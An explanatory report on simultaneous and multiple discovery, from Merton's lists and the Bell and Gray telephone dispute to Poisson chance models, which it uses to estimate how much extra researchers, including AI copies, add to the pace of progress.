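# What duplicated research and simultaneous discovery show about the value of extra researchers

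## How repeated discoveries bear on the value of extra researchers

Multiple discovery happens when two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called such a case a "multiple" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). A singleton is a discovery that only one person or team makes. Sociologists began collecting multiples in the early twentieth century to learn what makes discoveries happen. Economists worried that if researchers working at the same time often do the same thing, hiring twice as many of them will yield less than twice as much new knowledge.

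In a recent case of simultaneous discovery, Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara and Amit Sahai of UCLA submitted a proof of a theorem in quantum cryptography on July 23, 2026. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted his own proof of the same theorem three hours and eighteen minutes later. Both proofs concern unclonable encryption, which hides a message in a quantum state so that an interceptor cannot split it into two copies that both become readable once the key is revealed. Before July, nobody had an efficient scheme that gave strong security without further assumptions. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that neither team knew of the other. However, both had heard the problem at a talk in Berkeley earlier that month, and both credited the central idea to the same AI model, which Scientific American's *Two research efforts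 gave AI the same open problem* identifies as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

Judging by submission times, the second team added almost nothing. Without Ragavan, the theorem would have arrived at the same minute, and without Ananth and Sahai, it would have arrived that same afternoon. But Ragavan's *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (2026) also derives a scheme for longer messages and repeated use, under one further assumption. Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai have since written a joint paper, *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026). In August, Coladangelo, Liu and Xie reported a further result in *Unclonable encryption from BB84 states* (2026), which the AI model found after they had included the work of both July teams in its prompts. At the start of July, nobody could have known which team would succeed, or whether either would, and Ragavan had tried the problem a couple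 of years earlier and failed.

### The idea production function

The general form of the question is this: if the number of researchers doubles, how much faster does knowledge grow? Growth economists answer it with an equation, the idea production function. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and R is current research effort, which you can think of as the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) sets how much progress a given amount of effort produces.

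The parallelization exponent, λ (lambda), determines how much the pace of progress rises when more people work at once. It is above 0 and, in this version, at most 1. Doubling R multiplies the pace by 2 to the power λ, so the pace doubles if λ is 1, rises 1.68-fold if λ is 0.75 and rises 1.32-fold if λ is 0.4. The idea difficulty exponent, β (beta), determines how fast further progress gets harder as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ R^λ A^(−β), so with a positive β and a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. Jones (2021) uses this growth-rate form in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* and points out that the version with φ (phi) found elsewhere in the literature is equivalent, with φ equal to 1 − β.

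A small difference in λ matters a great deal when the workforce changes a lot, but little otherwise. The table gives the factor by which the pace of progress rises when the new researchers start, before advances in technology make their work harder.

| λ | Twice the researchers | Ten times | A thousand times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 5.6 | 178 |
| 0.4 | 1.32 | 2.5 | 16 |

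The equation also distinguishes the average researcher from the marginal one, the next to join. The average researcher's output is total output divided by R, and the next researcher adds only λ times that average. If λ is 0.4 and a field's members average one discovery a year, one more member adds 0.4 discoveries a year to the field's total. This is true even if the newcomer is as good as everyone else and is credited with as many discoveries, because a colleague would have made some of those discoveries anyway.

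Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, built this gap into a model of corporate research. A firm deciding whether to enter a field expects the average return, while society gets the marginal one, so crowding by itself pushes firms to do too much research. They allow for accidental crowding, as when two researchers unknowingly find the same improvement in inkjet printing, and for deliberate crowding in a patent race, where several firms chase an invention knowing that only the first will get the patent. (They also found that other forces, chiefly the inventor's failure to capture the full value of an invention, usually outweigh the crowding, so that firms end up doing too little research overall.)

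### Repetition, serial steps and harder ideas

Extra researchers may add less than earlier ones did for three reasons, and only the first results in repeated discoveries that can be counted.

Extra researchers may repeat one another's work. Two identical papers are worth little more than one, whereas two identical factories make twice as many cars as one. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) calls the repeated work "mostly worthless", since any number of people can use an idea once somebody has it.

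Some of the work may also consist of serial steps, which have to wait for earlier work to finish however many people are available. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. Its engineers must identify an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over, and no number of extra engineers using today's tools could do this in ten minutes. Ragavan's work on his proof also involved serial steps. He ran the AI model in two-hour stretches, looked at what it had produced and redirected it, and a hundred more students could not have started the third stretch before the second ended.

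*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's Law, a formula from computer science, to people working with AI. If a fraction s of a job is serial and N workers share the rest perfectly, the job goes 1/(s + (1−s)/N) times faster. If a tenth of the job is serial, ten workers finish it 5.3 times faster and a thousand workers 9.9 times faster, but no number of workers can make it ten times faster. The idea production function has no such ceiling. Trammell's main objection to it is that, with any positive λ, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. A λ that fits a slowly growing workforce may therefore be badly wrong for one that grows a thousandfold. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also uses Brooks's Law, the rule that the burden of communication rises with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and twenty people form 190.

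Finally, the easy ideas run out. β represents this effect, which would occur even if a single researcher worked alone. Tadepalli gives two examples from AI, where developers have already taken the gains from removing duplicated text from training data and from balancing a model's size against the amount of data, and can't get those gains again. Jones gives the example of computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s on, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start.

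The chip figures also show why counting repeated discoveries is useful. If λ is 1, they imply a β of about 0.2. But steady growth requires only that R^λ rise in step with A^β, so a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1 would fit the same history exactly. Growth data of this kind give the ratio of the two exponents, but not how much of the slowdown comes from crowding and how much from harder ideas. Tadepalli has the same problem with AI, where the data identify λ only jointly with the other exponents. The ratio is enough for many purposes, but not for predicting what a sudden surge of researchers would do this year, before technology has had time to change, because that depends almost entirely on λ. Counting duplicated research offers a way to estimate λ without growth data.

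### What a count of repeats leaves out

A single count gives the share of work that researchers repeat at one size of the field, but λ depends on how that share changes as the field grows. Suppose 10 of a field's 100 projects are repeats, leaving 90 that add something. If the field grows to 200 projects and 20 are repeats, useful output doubles and λ is 1, despite the duplication. If 50 of the 200 are repeats, useful output rises from 90 to 150, a factor of 1.67, and λ is about 0.74. Estimating λ therefore requires counts at two or more sizes, or a theory of how repeats arise.

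Merton treated simultaneous discoveries and later rediscoveries together because both show that a discovery did not depend on one mind, but they have different implications for λ. Simultaneous discoveries come from many people working on a problem at once, while rediscoveries happen when a finding fails to reach those who could use it. After Henry Cavendish died, other scientists repeated many of the discoveries he had left unpublished, and they would have done so in a small scientific community as well as in a large one. If rediscovery takes the same share of effort whatever the size of the field, it lowers δ and leaves λ unchanged. A list that mixes the two will therefore overstate how much duplication comes from adding researchers.

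Other errors have the opposite effect. A team that learns another team has beaten it to a result may drop the project and publish nothing. Two teams may pursue the same dead end, and neither is likely to write it up. In the equation, λ also has to account for every loss that comes from working at the same time, including losses from waiting and communication, which produce no duplicates.

Merton thought that the fashionable worry about "wasteful duplication" confused redundant work with superfluous work. Lists of multiples rarely record how many teams tried and failed, so they cannot show that one team would have been enough. If two teams each have an independent 50 percent chance of solving a problem within the year, there is a 25 percent chance that both succeed and a historian records a multiple. There is also a 25 percent chance that only the second team succeeds, and the historian then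 records a singleton, with no sign that the second team made the difference. Together the teams have a 75 percent chance of finding a solution. A third team would add 12.5 percentage points and a fifth only about 3. Merton wanted to find the point where adding another team stops raising the chance appreciably, but admitted that he had barely formulated the problem, let alone solved it. He granted that duplication may well be wasteful on routine problems, which anyone who works on them seriously is bound to solve. He also noted that a discovery made twice is more likely to be noticed and more likely to be true.

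His argument is a good reason not to count every multiple as a loss, but it does not show that extra researchers add as much as earlier ones. Even in this favorable example, the second team adds half as much as the first, and the third adds half as much as the second.

Extra researchers can duplicate some work and still speed up a project. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which describes a shared archive through which automated AI laboratories read each other's papers, compared three laboratories running in parallel with one running alone. The three cost $279.60 in total, against $92.00 for the one, and duplicated some of each other's experiments, but they reached the performance milestones sooner. This combination of waste and added speed corresponds to a λ between 0 and 1. Work can also add no speed even when it duplicates nothing. In Trammell's factory, an engineer who perfects a component while the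 whole line waits for a test of something else does not bring the finishing date forward.

### Researchers that can be copied

Human research effort has grown slowly enough that much of this has had little practical importance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an estimate of 4.3 percent a year on average from 1930 to 2015, or a doubling about every sixteen years. An AI system that can do research could increase the number of researchers much faster, because its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, and better software lets the same chips run more. The last column of the table then becomes relevant, because a thousandfold increase in researchers could speed progress 178-fold or 16-fold, depending on λ. Forecasters who model automated research have to choose a value for λ.

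It is doubtful that a number taken from human science carries over to AI, and the error could go in either direction. Copies of an AI model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, which should make them easier to coordinate than people. But they also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the example of the two teams, the second team raised the chance of a solution from 50 to 75 percent only on the assumption that it could succeed where the first failed. If both teams use the same model and fail on the same problems, the second adds nothing to the chance of a solution, and when both succeed, they are likely to do so on the same day. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to train AI teams to be more varied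 than human ones, though AI teams are now much less varied.

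## Lists of simultaneous discoveries, 1917 to 1966

Writers used simultaneous discoveries to argue about genius before anyone used them to judge how many researchers a field needs. Francis Galton, the English statistician who held that talent runs in families, remarked in *English Men of Science* (1874) that simultaneous discovery was "notoriously frequent" among patented inventions. In *The Superorganic* (1917), the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber listed cases including oxygen (Joseph Priestley and Carl Scheele), photography (Louis Daguerre and Henry Fox Talbot), natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace) and the telephone. He argued that if two people who had never met could make the same discovery within months of each other, the state of their civilization explained it better than their inborn gifts did. As the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner explains, Kroeber was trying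 to establish culture as something that anthropologists could study independently of heredity.

Kroeber's most striking case was Gregor Mendel, whose laws of inheritance attracted almost no notice when he published them in 1866. Three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, announced them again in 1900. Kroeber concluded that the discovery had to come in that year and could not have come earlier. Edward Sapir replied in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* in 1917 that Kroeber had chosen a field that favored his argument. Sapir thought that scientists converge largely because they all study the same natural world, and that the argument would be much harder to make for religion or art.

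The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the first long list in 1922, with 148 discoveries and inventions. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know this beforehand, and that it does not depend on any single inventor. They reasoned that the ability of a large population hardly changes from one century to the next, so a burst of invention must come from growth in the stock of things that inventors can combine, such as the boat and the steam engine, which made the steamboat inevitable.

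Ogburn and Thomas drew on published histories, and in practice a shared name and two claimants were enough for an entry. They listed five claimants for the steamboat and nine for the telescope, whose claims dated from 1558 to 1609. They thought the list "could be extended considerably by further research" (quoted in Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*).

### Merton's 264 cases

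Merton complained in 1963 that the subject had stood still for forty years. From Francis Bacon onward, people had kept rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery without taking it any further. He and Elinor Barber had closely examined 264 multiple discoveries. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) sorts them by the number of independent discoverers.

| Independent discoverers | Cases |
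|---|---|
| 2 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 |
| 4 | 17 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 |

The cases add up to 264, the total that Merton repeats in 1963. (Roughly) Daily, a blog, gives 261, quoting the writer Brian Potter. That is the sum of the first five rows, so somebody probably dropped the three cases with the most discoverers. About two thirds of the cases are doublets. The table covers 682 discoverers. On the crudest reading, each case needed only one of them, and the other 418 were unnecessary.

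Merton used a loose standard for sameness, counting "similar" discoveries by scientists working independently, whether days or decades apart. From these cases he drew a much stronger claim than Ogburn and Thomas had. He argued that multiples, which historians had treated as curiosities, are the normal case and that singletons are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). In his view every discovery is in principle a multiple, including those that only one person ever announced.

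The argument for that last step is that once a result is in print, others who were close to it stop or turn to something else, so historians find only one name. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes singletons on this view as forestalled multiples, and counts scientists' concern for priority among Merton's more plausible evidence. People who thought nobody else could make their discovery would have no reason to hurry. Darwin, who had left natural selection unpublished for many years, wrote to Charles Lyell that it seemed hard on him to lose his priority and, a few days later, that it was miserable of him to care. A century later, American biologists ran an information exchange partly to spare colleagues the distress of finishing a manuscript and then learning that someone else had done the work.

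This shows that scientists expect rivals, but not that every singleton had one. Merton's list cannot settle the matter, because he counts doublets as confirming his hypothesis and treats singletons as doublets that publication cut short. Testing the hypothesis would require finding the people who were beaten and seeing how close they were to the discovery, as later studies of scooped scientists have tried to do.

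Merton also used multiples to reconcile two views of genius. One held that great scientists cause the great advances, the other that they are dispensable because somebody else would have made their discoveries. Merton argued that others would have made them, but that it would have taken many scientists to do what one genius did. Edge quotes him as calling a genius "merely an efficient source of insight". In roughly 400 of the 661 papers and addresses of the physicist Lord Kelvin, Merton and Barber found 32 discoveries that a total of 30 other scientists had also made. Some of the 30 were as eminent as Hermann von Helmholtz, and others were minor figures. Kelvin was thus the equivalent of a considerable number of other scientists.

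If that is right, headcount is a poor measure of R, the research effort in the idea production function. Suppose a field doubles in size when the ablest people are already working in it. The newcomers will add less than the average researcher even if they duplicate no one's work, and an estimate of λ based on headcount will also reflect this difference in ability.

Besides defending redundancy in general, Merton warned that funders worried about waste might give only one grant per problem. That would certainly produce fewer multiples, but it might also produce fewer solutions. He observed that the thinly spread support of earlier times had let many scientists choose the same problem without knowing it.

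### Bell and Gray

The telephone appears in almost every account of multiple invention. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyers filed a patent application for it, and Elisha Gray's lawyers filed a caveat. Under the law of the time, a caveat was a notice that an inventor was still working on something and wanted a warning if anybody else tried to patent it. *Progression of the Inevitable* repeats the usual claim that both men applied for patents that day, but only Bell did.

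Neither man had a working telephone. In June 1875 Bell had heard the sound of a plucked steel reed come down a wire, and the instrument he built afterwards carried the murmur of a voice but no intelligible words. His patent application, headed "Improvements in Telegraphy", deals mostly with sending several telegraph messages along one wire. Its central idea is to replace the telegraph's on-and-off current with one that rises and falls in the same shape as a sound wave. Speech comes in toward the end and in the fifth and last claim. To produce the current, Bell relied chiefly on a piece of magnetized iron vibrating in front of an electromagnet. He also briefly mentioned varying the circuit's resistance by moving a wire up and down in a liquid.

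Gray was a professional inventor in Chicago who had already sent musical tones over telegraph wires. His caveat concerns speech from its first line. In the device it describes, the speaker's voice shakes a diaphragm, which moves a wire in a poorly conducting liquid, and the changing resistance varies the current. He had not built the device when he filed.

The Patent Office granted Bell's patent on March 7. Three days later he transmitted an intelligible sentence to his assistant, Thomas Watson, using a wire dipping into acidified water, a design much closer to Gray's drawing than to the main apparatus in his own patent. He soon went back to the electromagnet for public demonstrations.

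Whether Bell and Gray made the same invention depends on how it is described. If the invention is transmitting speech with a current that varies as the sound does, it is a doublet. The electromagnetic telephone is Bell's alone, while the liquid transmitter was Gray's design and gave Bell his first success. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, adds that a practical telephone still needed switches, amplifiers and transformers that neither man had.

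It is also doubtful that Bell and Gray worked independently. In March 1877 Bell wrote to Gray that all he knew of the caveat was that it had something to do with a wire vibrating in water, which was the important part. The patent examiner, Zenas Wilber, first swore that Bell had behaved properly, then swore in 1886 that he had let Bell see the caveat. Bell denied it. Western Union, which held Gray's rights, settled with the Bell company in 1879 and left the telephone business, and the Supreme Court upheld Bell's patents by four votes to three in 1888. The courts could not determine what Gray would have done without Bell, and Merton's inference looks less secure than usual here. Gray dropped his caveat, and later in 1876 he was still telling his lawyer that Bell's talking telegraph had little commercial value. Somebody would surely have built a telephone, but Gray might not have built one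 that year.

### Not identical, or not independent

The economist Jacob Schmookler made this complaint more generally in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He argued that many of the supposed duplicates on the Ogburn and Thomas list are different inventions under one name, and that many of the inventors knew of each other's work. James Rumsey's steamboat of 1787, for example, pumped water out at the stern, while Robert Fulton's of 1807 had paddle wheels. Galileo is among the nine claimants to the telescope, but he built his in 1609 after hearing reports of a Dutch one.

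The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test in *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983). Under his test, two scientists have made the same discovery only if it was the main point each was trying to make. By this standard the telephone is a poor example of simultaneous discovery, because transmitting speech was the whole subject of Gray's caveat but only one of the five claims in Bell's application.

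Independence is hard to establish even when everyone is honest. Merton collected cases of cryptomnesia, in which people mistake a forgotten memory for a new idea. The statistician W. Allen Wallis believed that he and a co-author had invented the way of numbering tables in their 1956 textbook. A correspondent pointed out that a 1932 handbook had used it, and Wallis realized that he probably had the handbook on his own shelf. Priestley admitted to repeating experiments whose results he had already published. This kind of duplication needs only one researcher, so it has no bearing on λ.

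Ione describes a further difficulty in listing discoveries that nobody was looking for. Several people had made X-ray images or fogged their photographic plates before Wilhelm Röntgen noticed the rays in 1895. One pair had filed their pictures away six years earlier, and William Crookes, who invented the tube they were all using, had blamed the fogging on a manufacturer's defect. The evidence fits the view that the discovery was bound to come, but it also fits the view that only Röntgen made it, since only he investigated. A compiler has to choose between these views before making an entry.

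Defenders of the lists have a fair reply to each objection. Borrowing cannot explain the discoveries that Cavendish left unpublished and others later made again. And inventions don't have to be identical to count as duplicates in economic terms, as long as they are substitutes. If Fulton's boat does nearly everything that Rumsey's would have done, having both benefits society only by the difference between them. So even if Schmookler is right, there is still duplication, but it is a matter of degree, which a list of cases cannot record. His objection also suggests that a count of 148 or 264 complete duplicates exaggerates the loss in the cases it covers.

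### A list without a denominator

Even a perfect list of multiples would not show how often discoveries are duplicated. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton looked for multiples and did not record the singletons they came across, so nobody can say what share of all discoveries the 264 multiples represent.

The share of discoveries that were repeats depends on how many singletons, or discoveries made only once, are added to Merton's table. If his cases were the only discoveries, 418 of 682, or 61 percent, would be repeats. Adding 1,000 singletons lowers the share to 25 percent, and adding 10,000 lowers it to 4 percent. The count of repeats is also incomplete, since Merton wrote that the history of science records thousands of multiples. Later work starts with a total. For example, Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* compares pairs of twin papers with the 29.3 million papers in a biomedical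 database.

A total would also have to use the same definition of a discovery as the list. The telephone is a multiple if it counts as one discovery, but counting the electromagnetic transmitter, the liquid transmitter and the shaped current separately gives more discoveries and a smaller share of repeats.

Multiple discoveries that caused quarrels are easier to find, because quarrels leave letters and pamphlets behind. Of the 36 multiples on Merton's list from before 1700, 92 percent led to strenuous disputes over priority. The figure falls to 72 percent for the eighteenth century and 33 percent for the first half of the twentieth. Merton thought that scientists might have been learning to expect others to make the same discoveries as the number of scientists grew. It is equally possible that most of the peaceful multiples of the seventeenth century are missing from the record, in which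 case the list is least complete for the period with the fewest researchers. That would undermine the comparison of most interest, which is how often discoveries were repeated when there were few researchers and when there were many.

Merton's table lists 179 doublets, 51 triplets and 17 quadruplets, but not the total number of discoveries. Later writers tried to estimate the number of singletons from these proportions.

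## Chance models of repeated discovery, 1963 to 1986

If chance alone decides who works on what, the proportions of doublets, triplets and quadruplets on a list are enough to work out how many discoveries were made by only one person and how many were made by nobody. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this idea with an apple tree in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). In his model, a thousand people each pick one of a thousand apples at random, without knowing what the others have chosen. Each apple stands for a possible discovery, and an apple chosen by more than one person is a multiple.

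### A thousand apples

The chance that a given person misses a particular apple is 999/1,000. The chance that all thousand people miss it is 999/1,000 raised to the power of 1,000, which is 0.368, so about 368 of the 1,000 apples stay on the tree. For exactly one person to pick the apple, that person has to choose it (a chance of 1/1,000) while the other 999 miss it. Any of the thousand could be that person, and adding up their chances gives 0.368 again. For exactly two, there are 499,500 possible pairs of people, and adding up their chances gives 0.184.

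With many people and many apples, these figures depend only on μ (mu), the average number of picks per apple, which is 1 in Price's example. The share of apples that exactly k people pick is

e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent events that are individually unlikely. Its predictions for μ = 1 and a thousand apples compare with Merton's list as follows.

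| People on the same apple | Price's model | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | no record |
| 1 | 368 | no record |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

The model produces 264 multiples, exactly as many as Merton had, but this match isn't evidence for the model. Nobody knows how many discoveries were available to make, so the model's number can be anything, and a thousand makes the totals agree. The proportions of doublets, triplets and larger multiples do test the model. It fits well up to quadruplets and then fails, predicting less than one case of six or more discoverers where Merton had eleven.

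If Price's model is roughly right, most discoveries are singletons, made by only one person, contrary to Merton's view. In the model, 1,000 people reach for 1,000 apples, which represent possible discoveries. They pick 632 apples, and 368 of those, or 58 percent, are each picked by only one person. The remaining 368 of the 1,000 apples go unpicked.

### Simonton and the discoveries nobody made

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton describes a series of tests of this idea in *Abstracts 1-199*, a summary of his own papers. In 1978 he reported that the Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that compilers had probably missed many multiples, especially those with few discoverers, and that a large proportion of possible discoveries end in total failure. If so, technical progress is largely indeterminate. He thought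 luck mattered so much that the "great genius" theory was no more tenable than the theory that society makes discoveries inevitable.

A year later he compared three explanations of multiples (chance, genius and the spirit of the age) using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. In four tests, he examined how multiples were distributed overall, how they were distributed within disciplines, whether eminent scientists took part in more of them, and whether eminent scientists made the discovery first more often. Chance explained the results best, followed by the spirit of the age.

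Simonton called a discovery that nobody makes a "nullton". In 1986 he put the probability of a nullton at over one third and said that multiples were less common than either singletons or nulltons. In the Poisson model, the probability of a nullton is e^(−μ), which exceeds one third only if μ is below about 1.1. At that value, 55 percent of the discoveries that people do make are singletons, and at any lower value the share is higher.

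The fit is weaker evidence for the model than "almost all the variation" suggests. By the same standard, Price's figures account for 99 percent of the variation in the last five rows of the table above, because doublets are so numerous that an error of nearly twentyfold in the bottom row barely affects the result. The ratios between neighboring rows provide a stricter test. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3, the ratio of quadruplets to triplets is μ/4, and so on, so each neighboring pair of rows in Merton's list gives its own estimate of μ. Doublets and triplets give 0.85, triplets and quadruplets give 1.33, the next pair gives 1.76, and the pair after that, which rests on only 14 cases, gives 8. If the model were right, these estimates would differ only by chance, but they rise at every step.

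Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail in four collections: Merton's 264 cases, 1,434 that Simonton gathered by hand over a decade, 880 from a database of protein structures and 624 from a database of journal articles. A power law fitted all four better than a Poisson distribution, which predicts far fewer discoveries with many claimants.

Li and colleagues use a generous definition of a multiple in their newest collection. They looked for papers that later authors cite instead of the earlier work those papers built on, and treated two papers as versions of one discovery if both had displaced the same predecessor. Alonzo Church's 1936 paper and Alan Turing's 1937 paper both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the double helix and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper both displaced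 Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's triple helix. The DNA papers are a poor example of independent work, since Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data. But the long tail also appears in the two lists that historians compiled by hand, so it does not come from the citation method.

### Brannigan and Wanner's rival model

Price's model leaves out the fact that scientists read about one another's work in journals. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner included communication in a rival model in *Historical Distributions of Multiple Discoveries and Theories of Scientific Change* (1983). As Simonton describes it, they replaced the simple Poisson model with a "negative contagious" one. In a simple Poisson model, the chance that somebody makes a discovery does not depend on how many people have already made it. Under negative contagion, each discovery lowers the chance of another,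 as one would expect if everyone else stops when they hear of the first. Brannigan and Wanner thought that the spirit of the age produced discoveries and that communication limited the repeats.

Simonton replied in 1986 that the simple Poisson model is the contagious Poisson model with contagion set to zero, and that contagion was very close to zero in the data. In a simple Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean. Negative contagion lowers the variance below the mean, and positive contagion raises it above. Simonton found the variance and the mean nearly equal. The slight contagion he found was positive in his own data, in Merton's and in Ogburn and Thomas's, so one discovery went with a slightly higher chance of another, whereas Brannigan and Wanner's account requires negative contagion.

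Simonton has the stronger case about the sign, and the long tail in Merton's list also supports it, but the sign may not show what he took it to show. Even without contagion, if some problems attract more people than others, the popular ones will collect many discoverers and the obscure ones one or none, so the variance will exceed the mean. For one common pattern of uneven popularity, a gamma distribution, the resulting counts have mathematically the same distribution as under positive contagion, so no table of doublets and triplets could distinguish the two. For the same reason, the long tail does not by itself establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that multiple discoveries are not independent. Communication could also be preventing many repeats without changing the sign, if uneven popularity raises the variance by more than communication lowers it.

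Simonton ran six simulations in succession, all with the same basic chance mechanism, adding complications such as exhaustion, news of successes and failures, and varying odds of success. All six produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and so on, but different numbers of nulltons, the potential discoveries that nobody made. So even a complete list of multiples cannot show how many discoveries went unmade.

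### From apples to λ

None of these writers was trying to estimate λ. The link to λ below is this report's own derivation from Price's assumptions, so any errors in it are not theirs.

Suppose that D discoveries are within reach during some period, all equally easy and equally valuable, and that researchers make μ attempts on each of them on average. An attempt here means one that would succeed if nobody else were working on the problem. The number of discoveries made is the number of apples with at least one hand on them:

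F = D (1 − e^(−μ))

Now raise research effort by 1 percent, so that μ also rises by 1 percent. The number of discoveries goes up by 1 percent of D μ e^(−μ), which is the derivative of F with respect to μ, multiplied by μ. Dividing by F gives the percentage rise in discoveries for each percentage rise in effort. That is what λ measures in the idea production function:

λ = μ e^(−μ) / (1 − e^(−μ)) = μ / (e^μ − 1)

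The numerator of the middle expression is the Poisson share of potential discoveries that exactly one person makes, and the denominator is the share that at least one person makes. So λ equals the share of actual discoveries that are singletons.

Removing one successful attempt at random loses a discovery only if nobody else made it. If there are A successful attempts and F discoveries, S of which were made only once, the average loss is S/A and the average output per attempt is F/A. The marginal attempt therefore adds S/F as much as the average one. The same rule holds for the two teams with independent 50 percent chances. The chance that exactly one succeeds is two thirds of the chance that at least one does, and the second team adds two thirds of the average per team.

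| μ | Share of possible discoveries made | λ (singleton share) | Gain from doubling effort | Gain from unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.95 | 1.90-fold | 10.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.77 | 1.61-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 1 | 63% | 0.58 | 1.37-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 2 | 86% | 0.31 | 1.14-fold | 1.2-fold |

Price's tree thus has a λ of 0.58. Simonton's claim about nulltons implies a λ of more than 0.55. Merton's list gives 0.63 if μ is estimated from the doublets and triplets alone. It gives 0.46 if μ is chosen to match the average of 2.58 discoverers per multiple, which gives more weight to multiples with many discoverers. If Simonton was right that lists mostly miss the smaller multiples, λ should be higher than Merton's list suggests. With twice as many doublets and the same number of triplets, the estimate of 0.63 would rise to 0.80.

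In the apple model, λ falls as more pickers join, so a value of λ at one level of effort can't be extrapolated far. If λ stayed at 0.58, a thousandfold increase in effort from μ = 1 would speed up discovery 56-fold. The model allows only a 1.6-fold gain, because 63 percent of the apples are already being picked at μ = 1. This is probably too pessimistic about science, where one discovery often makes others possible, but those new opportunities take time to appear.

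### Uneven trees

Some discoveries are much easier than others, or much more fashionable, and the long tail suggests that the differences are large. Happily, the rule survives them. Let discovery i attract μ_i attempts on average, and let extra effort raise every μ_i by the same percentage. Adding up over all discoveries gives

λ = Σ μ_i e^(−μ_i) / Σ (1 − e^(−μ_i))

The numerator is still the expected number of singletons and the denominator is still the expected number of discoveries, because the argument from removing an attempt does not require all discoveries to be alike.

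Estimating the singleton share from a list of multiples can give a figure that is much too low. Consider 900 obscure problems that draw an average of 0.2 attempts each and 100 fashionable ones that draw an average of 3. Researchers solve about 258 of these problems, and 162 of the solutions are singletons, so the singleton share λ is 0.63. A historian who collects only the multiples will find about 37 doublets and 23 triplets. Fitting a Poisson distribution to them gives a mean μ of 1.9 attempts per problem and a λ of 0.34. The estimate is too low because most of the multiples come from the fashionable problems, while nine tenths of the singletons come from the obscure ones. The estimates of λ from Merton's list may well be too low for the same reason, and correcting them would require counting singletons directly.

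Counts of that kind can look very different. Clancy cites one in which 197 of 3,488 new terms were introduced by more than one paper within a year. The other 94 percent were singletons, so the rule gives a λ of 0.94.

### When the rule fails

A count of singletons can overstate λ when scientists abandon work after a rival publishes. Suppose 80 of a field's 100 discoveries look like singletons, but in 20 of those cases a second team had nearly finished and gave up when the first published. Without the first team, those 20 discoveries would have been delayed only briefly, so the λ that matters for the pace of research is closer to 0.6 than to 0.8. If Merton was right that a rival stood close behind every discovery, λ could be near zero even if every recorded discovery were a singleton.

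Publication also saves effort, because people who hear of a result in time can do something else. Suppose Price's thousand pickers come in ten groups of a hundred, and each group can see which apples are already gone. They pick about 900 different apples instead of 632, because only people in the same group can pick the same apple. The μ that determines waste is therefore the number of attempts per discovery between rounds of news, not over a century. Merton's list includes discoveries made decades apart, so the μ from his table is hard to interpret as the rate for any particular period.

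The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan worked out a version of this for mathematics in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* (2011). In their model, proofs of a theorem arrive at random, and a second proof counts as independent only if it arrives before news of the first has spread, which they generously assumed takes a year. They looked at five problems that two people or teams had solved at about the same time. The problems had taken between 6 and 53 years to solve, about 27 on average. Rounding the average to 25 years, they estimated that one prominent theorem in 25, or 4 percent, should have two independent provers. If collisions were the only source of loss, λ would be about 0.96.

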